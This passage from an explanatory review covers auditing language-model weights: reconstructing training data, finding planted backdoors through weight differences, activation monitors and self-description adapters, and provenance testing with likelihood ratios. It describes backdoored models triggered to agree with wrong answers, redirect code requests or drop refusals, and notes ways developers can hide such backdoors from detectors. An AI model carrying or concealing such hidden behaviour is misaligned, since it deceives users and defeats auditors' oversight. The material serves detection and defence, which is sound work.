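If a training input (3, 1) with coefficient 1 is replaced with (4, 1) and (2, 1), each with coefficient 0.5 and the same label, the two new inputs average to the old one. A ReLU unit is linear as long as it stays on or stays off, so if all three inputs switch on the same hidden units, the two new gradients also average to the old gradient. The sum still equals θ, so both the real training set and the false one satisfy the equation. Conversely, two examples with the same label that switch on the same units can be merged into a weighted average.

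Moving the two copies too far apart would usually switch some hidden unit on or off. This limit doesn't apply to a pixel that is black, with value 0, in every training image, such as one in a corner. In a two-layer network that satisfies the conditions, the weights into each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training images, so the weight on that pixel is also 0. The auditor could split an image into one copy with a corner value of 1,000 and another with −1,000 without changing the hidden units or the output, so both copies would stay on the margin. Larger values would work too, so splitting every image this way can give a false training set as far from the real one as we like.

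This works whenever the training inputs leave some direction unused, which is always true when there are fewer examples than values per input. If the inputs barely use a direction, the copies can still move apart, but only by a limited amount.

The theorem shows that the false set satisfies the equation for θ, but a network trained on that set might settle on different weights that also satisfy the conditions. An auditor could test this by training a network on the false set, the equivalent of a proof game in chess. The reconstruction method doesn't include this step, and its measure of fit can't replace it.

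In an experiment with artificial data, that measure barely distinguished better reconstructions from worse ones. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and started the reconstruction from candidates at various distances from the origin. The final misfit was always between 330 and 332, yet the reconstructed points were farther from the real ones when the starting distance was wrong. In a second experiment, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran the reconstruction without using any information about this shift. With a shift of 0.5, the results vaguely resembled a few training images. With a shift of 5, the reconstruction failed completely. Many of the results looked like blends of several images, as expected from merging.

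Refael and colleagues also conclude that networks closer to satisfying the conditions are harder to attack, because their examples can be split farther apart. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. These findings are compatible because Haim and colleagues used the pixel range, which rules out distant splits, while the theorem assumes that the auditor knows no such limit.

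### When only one dataset fits

*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the equations have a single solution for two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power.

| Power | What the weights can reveal about the examples on the margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | Their weighted sum |
| 2 | The weighted sum of each example's products of pairs of values |
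| 3 or more | The individual examples, under further conditions |

Suppose one training set contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), all with the same label and coefficient. In both sets, the squares of the first values add up to 1, as do the squares of the second values, and the products of the first and second values add up to 0. We therefore can't tell the two sets apart from the weights of a network that squares its inputs. We can with a network that cubes them, because the cubes of the first values add up to 1 in the first set and −0.296 in the second.

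The theorem also requires the inputs to be linearly independent and have length 1, and the network to have enough hidden units with sufficiently different weights. For cubic units and inputs of dimension d, the minimum is d(d + 1)/2 units, or 307,720 for MNIST images. The networks of Haim and colleagues had 1,000 in each hidden layer. This minimum may not be necessary, so training data might also be recoverable from smaller networks. Still, the theorem doesn't explain those successful reconstructions, which also used ReLU units.

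The requirement that inputs have length 1 is itself prior knowledge. This condition alone rules out splitting an example into two, because a point on a sphere is never the average of two other points on that sphere.

Even when there is only one solution, it can be hard to find. When Shen and colleagues ran Haim and colleagues' method on networks trained on 500 images, the misfit fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse. An auditor watching only the misfit wouldn't know when to stop. Although splitting candidates can produce false answers, Shen and colleagues improved the results by doing it whenever the search stalled.

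None of these theorems covers transformers, but counting shows that weights can't uniquely determine the pretraining data. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits in total. Its developers trained the earlier version on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, there would be far more possible datasets than possible weight files, so many datasets would have to produce the same file.

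A model's weights can hold enough information to distinguish between all the possible datasets for a short fine-tuning run. For example, 10,000 examples of 500 tokens make 5 million tokens. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of about 130,000, that is 85 million bits. But training doesn't necessarily store all of this information in the weights, so different datasets could still give the same weights.

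Fine-tuning also gives the auditor a known starting point. Refael and colleagues cite an earlier method by Loo and colleagues for reconstructing private data from fine-tuned models. It has been proven that this method can recover the entire training set if the network is infinitely wide and the inputs have length 1.

### Prior knowledge as the rules of the game

Weights have no equivalent of the rules of chess, which limit the moves that could have led to a position, so an auditor who wants to identify a single training set has to assume constraints on the data.

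| Assumption | What it excludes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values lie between 0 and 1 | Splits that push values out of range; many altered batches | The image format, unless the developer rescaled or shifted the values |
| Every input has length 1 | Splitting one valid input into two others | The model's code, if it rescales its inputs |
| Inputs consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary | Inputs altered by tiny amounts | The vocabulary file released with the model |
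| The data come from a particular collection | Everything outside the collection | Documentation, or a guess |

In the example with the black corner pixel, the pixel-range rule excludes every split that changes that pixel, because one copy would have a negative value however small the split. The rule still allows the auditor to merge two similar images, since the average of two valid images is also valid.

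For language models, the vocabulary is the firmest constraint on the training data, but it allows a huge number of possible texts. A pool of candidate texts, like the one SELECT needs, narrows them down, but it is a weaker constraint because the developer may have used text from outside the pool.

A developer can also deliberately violate an auditor's assumptions about the training data. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the data by a secret constant to protect it from reconstruction. An auditor who assumed ordinary pixel values would then exclude the real training set.

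## Finding behaviours that fine-tuning added

Two training sets that produce the same weights also produce the same behaviour. An auditor who can't tell which one the developer used can still investigate what the model learned to do, which is often what matters for a safety audit.

Testing the model on many prompts can reveal some of the behaviours that fine-tuning added, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless a prompt happens to contain the secret trigger. The weights behind the hidden behaviour are in the file either way, so some researchers have looked for added behaviours without running the suspect model. Others compare its weights with the base model's and also run both models. Running the model has usually worked better, though most of the evidence comes from small models fine-tuned to do one odd thing.

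### Turning a weight difference into words

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of this vector with one stored for that token.

An auditor can score a weight difference the same way, using the singular value decomposition from the rank test. If a matrix writes to the residual stream, the strongest columns in the decomposition of its change are the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the matrix's output. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the strongest column is (0.6, 0.8).

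| Token | Stored list | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| invalid | (0.5, 1) | 1.10 |
| test | (1, −0.5) | 0.20 |
| return | (−0.7, 0.4) | −0.10 |

Fine-tuning probably changed how this model uses the word "invalid". The auditor can't yet tell whether the word became more or less likely, because the decomposition could equally have produced (−0.6, −0.8) and flipped the signs in the matching row.

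This calculation assumes that later layers pass on a direction from the middle of the network unchanged. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, corrected for the effect of those layers with a matrix called the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. Computing it requires running the base model but not the suspect model. The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in copies of Qwen3.5-4B and tested 12 versions, half of them trained to leave less trace in ordinary use. A refined version of the lens ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten for 11 of the 12.

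An auditor would find this harder than the score suggests. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it in ranked lists from every layer. Some words in these lists also come from harmless parts of the training. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The comparison showed that refusal words, which had seemed to reveal one LoRA backdoor, were not evidence of it.

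### Recovering a trigger

These word lists concern what a model writes. To find a trigger, an auditor has to examine the matrices that read each token. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers, and then computes for every token

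salience = ‖ΔW x‖

where ΔW is the difference in one matrix and x is the list of numbers that the matrix receives for that token. Khilar measures x once by running the base model. If training taught the model to react to a token, its salience should be high.

Salience alone is nearly useless, because some tokens score high in every fine-tune of the same base model. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's salience lies above that token's average among clean fine-tunes. Suppose a common word has a salience of 5, and its clean average is 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It would score 0.4. If "ledger" has a salience of 2, and its clean average is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would score 6.

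Khilar finalized the method before testing it on new trigger phrases. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two model families, the top-ranked of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger, for example "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" that didn't change the model's answers, so the auditor would still have to run the model on phrases containing the word to find the full trigger.

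The method detects a mark left by training, which is separate from the mechanism that produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored the base value of every weight that the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still returned its trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a related method ranked the trigger just as high in the control models. A high rank is therefore better evidence that the phrase was in the training data than that it affects the model's behaviour now.

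There is little reason yet to expect this method to work on a commercial model. Khilar tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples. Khilar also cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

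### Giving a language model a summary of the change

Claude did poorly when Kundu and Ahmed asked it to infer training data from a network's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave the reviewing model, GPT-6 Astra, much less to read. A fixed script reduced each weight difference to one page. GPT-6 Astra also received six example tasks and a few sentences about what the fine-tuning should have changed, and had to decide whether the training had done anything else that affected security.

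Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the code send its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The first of the page's two tables lists words close to the strongest directions of the weight difference, as in the example above. For the second, the script takes tokens from the example answers, such as "test", and feeds each token's stored list of numbers to the last feed-forward layer of both models. It then subtracts the base model's output from the fine-tuned model's and lists the five words that the change raises most. The subtraction keeps the sign, so raised words can be told apart from lowered ones. In one backdoored model, the change at "test" raised "invalid" more than any other word, and none of 22 clean fine-tunes raised it there.

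This calculation does run one layer on single tokens, but no text passes through the whole model. For comparison, Bulut gave the same reviewer a page made by running both models on the six example tasks and listing the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely.

| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
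| Clean, trained alongside the backdoored ones | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Clean, each with its own data and random seed | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The reviewer flagged 40 backdoored models from the weights and described the change correctly in all of them. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when told in its instructions that the new address was intended.

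The summary failed on the LoRA adapters because it covered the wrong part of the model. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last feed-forward layer was identical to the base model's and the table that depends on it was empty. The other table included a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of those. The output comparison shows that the adapters had learned the backdoor. A summary that traced changes through the attention layers might do better.

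The summary accounts for most of the successes. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, although it flagged 26 of the 320 separately trained clean ones. The script's cutoff didn't work for a 1-billion-parameter model, where it flagged 17 of 27 clean versions. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the clean versions and all 9 backdoored ones. In Bulut's earlier work, a language model that had the raw weights and could run its own code picked the backdoored model from all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17.

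The page also worked best on one kind of backdoor. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to an ending Bulut hadn't used when designing the page, but only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It also flagged 2 of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed.

Another problem with applying this to a commercial release is that the summary compares each row with clean fine-tunes, which Bulut made with the same training settings as the suspects. An outsider rarely knows a company's settings and couldn't afford to repeat its post-training many times. Khilar found that the settings can matter. Two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, looked backdoored until Khilar corrected for the size of their weight changes.

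### Watching the changed directions while the model runs

An auditor can also monitor which inputs activate the strongest directions, without translating those directions into words. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 strongest output directions from the change in each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 from the change in its feed-forward output matrix. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the software computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, which are its internal values for each token. It records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, then flags any later conversation in which a similarity falls outside that direction's range.

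The expected number of false alarms follows from the same reasoning as the shuffling test for a shared base. If n ordinary conversations come from the same source, the last one has a chance of at most about 2/n of setting a new high or low in any one direction. With t directions,

false-positive rate ≤ about 2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual conversation often sets several records at once.

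Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table shows how often the monitor flagged requests with the trigger, before and after the model answered.

| Training of the backdoored models | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged after the answer | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
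| LoRA, a fifth kind | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's text reports 93% to 100%, which leaves out the weak LoRA case. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor missed those requests because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats, so the recorded range already included them. Other trigger words gave much better results.

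The same monitor can detect training meant to remove knowledge. It flagged 91% of answers to questions about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of answers about hazardous biology and computer security from a model trained to forget those subjects.

The monitor reacts when somebody uses the trigger, so high detection rates here don't mean an auditor could find the backdoor before release. An auditor who searches a collection of conversations for those that activate each direction most strongly will find only behaviours that occur in the collection.

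### What narrow fine-tuning does to unrelated text

The subject of some fine-tuning can be detected in a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer, then averaged the differences over all the samples at each of the first five tokens. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the averaged differences translated into words such as "Culinary". Adding a multiple of such a difference to the model's activations made the model bring recipes into answers about other subjects.

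The study tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their training had taught them false facts, bad advice, a love of cats, or a game in which the model hides a word. An agent built on GPT-5 used the words and the altered answers to work out the purpose of each model's training.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad purpose | Also got most of the details |
|---|---|---|
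| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by making text about baking more likely, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the base model's. The models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, while two of the three tested did better on ordinary text.

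Varied training data weakened the trace, as expected if that explanation is right. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning examples made the subject much harder to identify. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning examples, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the broad subject. In one small Llama model, the trace disappeared even at one in ten, though that model also learned the false facts less well.

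Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, found a similar trace in models that answer questions about images. They compared several models with versions adapted to biomedicine, food or satellite imagery. The average size of the difference was similar with the correct images (0.265) and with blank ones (0.285).

Zeng and colleagues took 12 differences, four for each of three fields, and matched each one to the most similar field average from the other training runs. All 12 matches were correct. A method based on the words that the difference promoted got none right, and a method that combined the two got 58%, compared with 33% for guessing. An auditor could therefore miss the subject when reading the words but still recognise it by comparing the whole difference with reference models. This works only if the references include the right field, as with the adapters that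 Rane matched to datasets.

Mixing in ordinary data had far less effect in Zeng and colleagues' study, where replacing half of the biomedical examples with general ones shrank the trace by only 5%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Minder and colleagues, who measured how readable a trace was rather than its size. A trace can stay large without pointing clearly to one subject. A penalty designed to keep the model attending to images had a much larger effect, shrinking the trace by a factor of 20 to 64. A developer could therefore remove most of the trace unintentionally while trying to improve the model.

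Petrowitsch and colleagues tried several ways of concealing a backdoor. One defeated the comparisons of activations and outputs but had little effect on their best weight reading. Others hid the backdoor from the weight readings but not from those comparisons. An auditor who suspects concealment should use both types of method.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get a plain description from the fine-tuned model itself. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

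1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each with a known change.
2. Train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes it answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
3. Add the same adapter to a new fine-tune of that base and ask the question.

In Goel and colleagues' main test, every copy brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only after a prompt that began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76 on a Qwen model and 4.82 on a Gemma model, while answers to the same question without the adapter scored about 1.2. The adapter didn't need the code, and it still worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. It was trained only on rank-1 LoRA changes, but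 it also did well on higher ranks and on full fine-tunes of the Gemma model. It did noticeably worse on full fine-tunes of the Qwen model.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the code, but the adapters failed on all 100 test copies of each of the five base models. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding what it does, because a model can recognise a code without having an easy way to reproduce it. Khilar's method couldn't have recovered the digits either, since it discards every candidate that isn't made of letters.

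The adapters didn't transfer between kinds of change. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter on models that had learned about a news event. It summarised new events well, scoring 4.22 and 4.56, but scored about 1.2 on hidden topics. The topic adapter scored between 1.1 and 1.3 on news. An auditor would therefore have to guess what kind of change to expect and train an adapter for it, but a commercial model has many kinds at once.

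In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole documents from LoRA adapters. The documents were skills, which are written instructions that developers give AI agents for a type of task. Developers sometimes convert skills into adapters to keep prompts short. The researchers listed the key instructions in each original document and had another model judge how many the recovered version contained.

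| Source of the recovered document | Key instructions recovered | With another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The most similar known document | 26.9% | – |
| Weights only, through promoted words and matching lines | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Weights only, through a learned encoding | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| The adapted model, run with a small trained writer | 38.7–43.7% | 1.3–1.5% |

As the last column shows, the learned encoding did just as well with the wrong adapter, so it was recovering what skill documents usually contain. Running the adapted model did recover instructions from the right adapter, but 39% of the instructions in the documents it produced had no support in the original.

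Recognising a document was much easier than writing it out. Another network, given only the weights, picked the correct document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test skills, but the learned encoding conveyed only about one bit of a document's content.

The best results also come from adapters that had stored the document's text during training. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the document, the trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning is closer to this case, since developers usually train on examples of the behaviour they want. For such adapters, Swadha and colleagues had an agent run the base and adapted models on real tasks and write instructions based on the differences. On simulated household tasks, these instructions gave the base model 58% to 71% of the improvement that the adapter had given. But an agent that saw only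 the task scores did as well when the behaviour was easy to guess. Useful instructions are therefore good evidence of what the adapter learned only if they contain something that couldn't be guessed from the task.

### From laboratory fine-tunes to commercial models

Commercial post-training covers so many subjects that a single word or direction may not be enough to describe it. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace in models with broad chat training. Models adapted to a whole field had weaker traces than the narrow fine-tunes, but some were still readable.

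An auditor has a better chance of finding a narrow fine-tuning stage added after commercial post-training. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test using the original pretrained model as the base, so the difference between the two models included both the chat training and the false facts added later. The agent did about as well as before. Choosing too distant an ancestor is therefore less of a problem here than when an auditor is looking for reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning.

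Zhong and Raghunathan made the most direct attempt to find behaviours added by broad post-training. They took the strongest directions from three widely used chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran a million conversations through each model. GPT-5.1 then summarised the conversations that activated each direction most and least. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's higher rate fits the summaries, but comparing three finished models doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused it.

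The developers of OLMo published its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the directions against samples from its supervised and preference training.

| Subject | Share of OLMo's fine-tuning examples | Directions whose summary mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |

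Midjourney prompts have as many directions as poetry, although they made up about one example in a thousand and poetry was roughly ten times as common. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may not change a model's behaviour much. The number of directions therefore can't be used to estimate the data mixture, and finding no directions about politics doesn't show that the fine-tuning data contained no politics.

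## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

The tests described so far produce p-values, ranks, similarity scores and lists of words. To turn these into a finding, an auditor has to ask how often a test would give the same result if the suspected history were false, and how likely that history was before the test.

### From a positive test to a probability

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, screened 176 public language models from 16 families for descent from known base models. They used a test from Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena's *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). The test compares outputs rather than weights, but the screening provides error counts from 2,560 pairs. The test gives the same random prompts to the suspect, the candidate base and several unrelated control models, and counts how often the next token from the candidate and from each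 control matches the suspect's. The result is positive if the candidate matches significantly more often than every control does.

| Pairs | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 160 true pairs of base and descendant | 146 | 14 |
| 2,400 unrelated pairs | 1 | 2,399 |

The test flagged 91% of the true pairs and 0.042% of the unrelated ones. A positive result therefore changes the odds of descent as follows:

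odds after = odds before × (146/160) / (1/2,400) = odds before × 2,190

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 possible base models, exactly one of which is the real base, and has no other reason to suspect one more than another. Each candidate starts at odds of 1 to 999, and a positive result raises those odds to about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. The remaining doubt comes from the number of candidates, since testing all of them would produce an average of 0.91 correct positives and 0.42 false ones.

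The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single false positive. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 0.23%, which would lower the multiplier from 2,190 to about 390.

| Odds before the test | Probability after, at the observed rate | Probability after, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.95% | 99.7% |
| 1 to 15, as in the screening | 99.3% | 96% |
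| 1 to 999 | 69% | 28% |
| 1 to 99,999 | 2% | 0.4% |

Even the upper limit may be too low. The 2,400 unrelated pairs seem to come from comparing each of 160 descendants with the base models of the 15 other families. Many pairs therefore share a model and aren't independent trials.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. It divides the odds by only about 11, so a suspicion of 50% falls to 8%.

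The multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the result is if the suspect descends from the candidate than if it doesn't. Treating it as the odds of descent is called the prosecutor's fallacy, or the transposed conditional. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, tells them to report the likelihood ratio and leave the final probability to the court. A model auditor can do the same and include a table like the one above, so that readers can apply their own starting odds.

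### Choosing the controls

Control models should resemble the candidate in everything except ancestry. Ideally they have the same architecture, because most weight comparisons need matrices of the same shape, and because models with the same design tend to share features such as the mostly positive LayerNorm weights behind the accusation against Upstage.

Nikolić and colleagues explain that unsuitable controls can cause both false positives and false negatives. If the candidate writes code and the controls are general language models, any other coding model may look like its descendant. If a control itself descends from the candidate, it raises the baseline and can hide a real relationship. Model cards are too unreliable to rule this out, so an auditor should also test the controls against the candidate.

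When several candidates stand out, the method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports all of them instead of only the closest. It tests whether the candidate with the most similar outputs is significantly closer to the suspect than the candidates are on average. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The method would still miss an ancestor whose outputs no longer resemble the suspect's.

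### An invented audit

The models, companies and results in this example are invented. A company releases Wren, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and says it trained Wren from scratch. A competitor says Wren is a modified copy of its model Alder, which has the same architecture and came out a year earlier. The auditor has both models' weights in 32-bit precision and five unrelated models of the same architecture. Nobody has published any other relative of Alder or Wren.

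| Step | Result | Histories removed | Histories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base test | Row matching gives p below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Wren and Alder, and 0.11 to 0.83 for Wren and the controls | Separate random starts, including distillation into fresh weights | Wren made from Alder; Alder made from Wren; both made from an unreleased parent |
| Rank test | The singular values of the difference fall to rounding level after the 32nd in every matrix | Ordinary full fine-tuning after the models diverged; a single LoRA run below rank 32 | One rank-32 LoRA run; two rank-16 runs, one after the other or on siblings; full fine-tuning followed by compression |
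| Ordering | No third relative to compare with | None, so the auditor abstains | All three orders from the base test |
| Data estimate | Of four subjects tested, the difference most resembles training on medical questions | None firmly; code, law and fiction become less likely as the main subject | Medical data from any source; a mixture; a subject not tested |
| Behaviour search | Wren recommends one brand of painkiller in 61 of 200 answers, and Alder in none | The two models treating the brand alike on these prompts | Deliberate promotion; an accident of the data; other behaviours that the search missed |

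To guard against mixing up files in the base test, the auditor downloads both models again and compares each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the published hash.

The rank test shows that the models diverged late and must share nearly all of their pretraining, because pretraining them separately would have left a difference of full rank. The test can't show which model came first, because subtracting Alder from Wren gives the same singular values as subtracting Wren from Alder.

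The distance between Alder and Wren can't show who copied whom. If Alder's developer obtained an early copy of Wren and modified it, the accused company is telling the truth and its accuser copied Wren.

Li, Zeng and colleagues identified which of two models was the parent by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose a parent with two weights is at (0, 0) and its two children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the second child as the witness. From the parent, the directions to the two children have a cosine similarity of 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent, (−1, 0), and to the witness, (−1, 1), have a similarity of 0.71, because both include reversing the first child's training. So if two models are known to be parent and child, the one with the lower similarity is probably the parent.

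The rule works if

cosine between the changes in the child and the witness < ½ × (size of the child's change / size of the witness's change)

If the witness moved ten times as far from the parent as the child did, a cosine of only 0.05 is enough to make the rule fail. With one witness, the rule gave the right direction for 95.3% of parent–child pairs, judged by the ancestry on their model cards. Kurtosis, the candidate one-way statistic in the chess comparison, gave the right direction for 74.4%.

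A witness might not have settled the Wren case, because the rule assumes that one model is the other's direct parent. When Li, Zeng and colleagues tried to distinguish parent–child pairs from siblings, they averaged 82.4% accuracy across the two kinds of pair. Rounding only the child to 8 bits raised accuracy from 94.0% to 99.25%, because the rounding error acts like part of the child's own training. By the same reasoning, rounding only the parent could also lead an investigator using the rule to mistake it for the child.

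Li, Zeng and colleagues recommend that the auditor abstain when there is no witness. The auditor can still report that Alder came out a year earlier, but this evidence comes from outside the weights, and a company can keep a model private for a long time before releasing it.

To estimate what data Wren was fine-tuned on, the auditor trained LoRA adapters on Alder using datasets from four subjects, then compared the adapters' sizes and singular values with those of the weight difference between Wren and Alder. Rane's similar classifier did little better than chance on datasets it hadn't seen, so the auditor's estimate is weak evidence unless the developer used one of the datasets tested.

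The behaviour result is firmer because the auditor ran both models with the same prompts, software and settings, so the weight difference must explain the painkiller recommendations. But the auditor can't say that fine-tuning added this behaviour without knowing which model came first, because if Alder was made from Wren, later training removed it.

### Why the results can't be multiplied

Several of these results come from the same weight difference, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count some of the evidence more than once. For two positive tests, the correct calculation is

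combined ratio = ratio for test 1 × (chance of a positive test 2 if the models are related and test 1 was positive) / (the same chance if they are unrelated)

Suppose two tests each have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The combined ratio is a million if the tests are independent, but it can be far lower if both measure how close the weights are, because whatever makes unrelated models pass the first test will often make them pass the second. If nine in ten unrelated models that pass the first test also pass the second, the second test multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the combined ratio is at most about 1,100.

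In the Wren audit, the rank test alone shows that the models are related, because separately trained matrices don't differ by only 32 directions. Row matching therefore adds almost no further evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator warns about similar double-counting and notes that investigators and courts may not be able to tell when two results are independent.

An auditor can combine some results from the same pair of models, such as the independent p-values that row matching gives for different layers. Zhu and colleagues used Fisher's method for this. For two p-values with product P, the combined value is

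P × (1 − ln P)

Two layers with p-values of 0.05 each give a combined p-value of 0.017. If the second value only repeated the first test, the correct combined value would still be 0.05, so an auditor can combine different layers this way but not several measurements of the same layer.

Human error also limits the total strength of the evidence. If auditors load the wrong file and get a false match once in 10,000 audits, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10,000, however small the p-value is.

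### Wording a finding

A verbal conclusion can easily mislead readers. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of photographs for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the conclusion that both showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, but on a European scale that phrase corresponds to ratios of 10,000 to 1,000,000.

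The Forensic Science Regulator's scale uses "more probable" for ratios of 10 to 100, "much more probable" for 100 to 1,000, and "very much more probable" for 1,000 to 10,000. The screening test's ratio of 2,190 falls under "very much more probable", but the cautious figure of 390 falls under "much more probable", so an auditor should give both numbers.

For many questions about a model's history, nobody has measured the error rates needed to calculate a ratio. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes a disagreement about what experts should do then. European guidelines require a numerical ratio for any assessment, while UK guidance allows a verbal assessment in suitable cases. The auditor therefore couldn't assess the evidence about Wren's training data under the European rule, but could assess it in words under the UK guidance and would have to say that the judgement rests on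 experience.

The following scale is a proposal for model audits.

| Wording | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Excluded | The history could not have produced the result, or would have done so less often than a limit set before testing. The report states the assumptions. |
| Consistent with | The history could have produced the result, but so could others. The report names them. |
| Favoured over named rivals | The result is more probable under this history than under each rival named. The report gives the ratio, or explains the judgement. |
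| Established | The statement is true in every history still on the list. The report gives the list and the assumptions. |

The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to avoid "consistent with" when they have only one side's account, because the findings may fit the alternative just as well. The scale still includes the phrase, but only for reports that list the other histories that fit the findings.

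A model auditor should also use "established" only relative to a published list of the histories considered, so that others can add to it. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard for all forensic disciplines, allows a categorical opinion only if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, object that examiners rule out a few alternatives by testing and dismiss the rest without saying so. This is an even bigger problem with weights, because an alternative history almost never makes the observed weights impossible.

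A finding for Wren could read:

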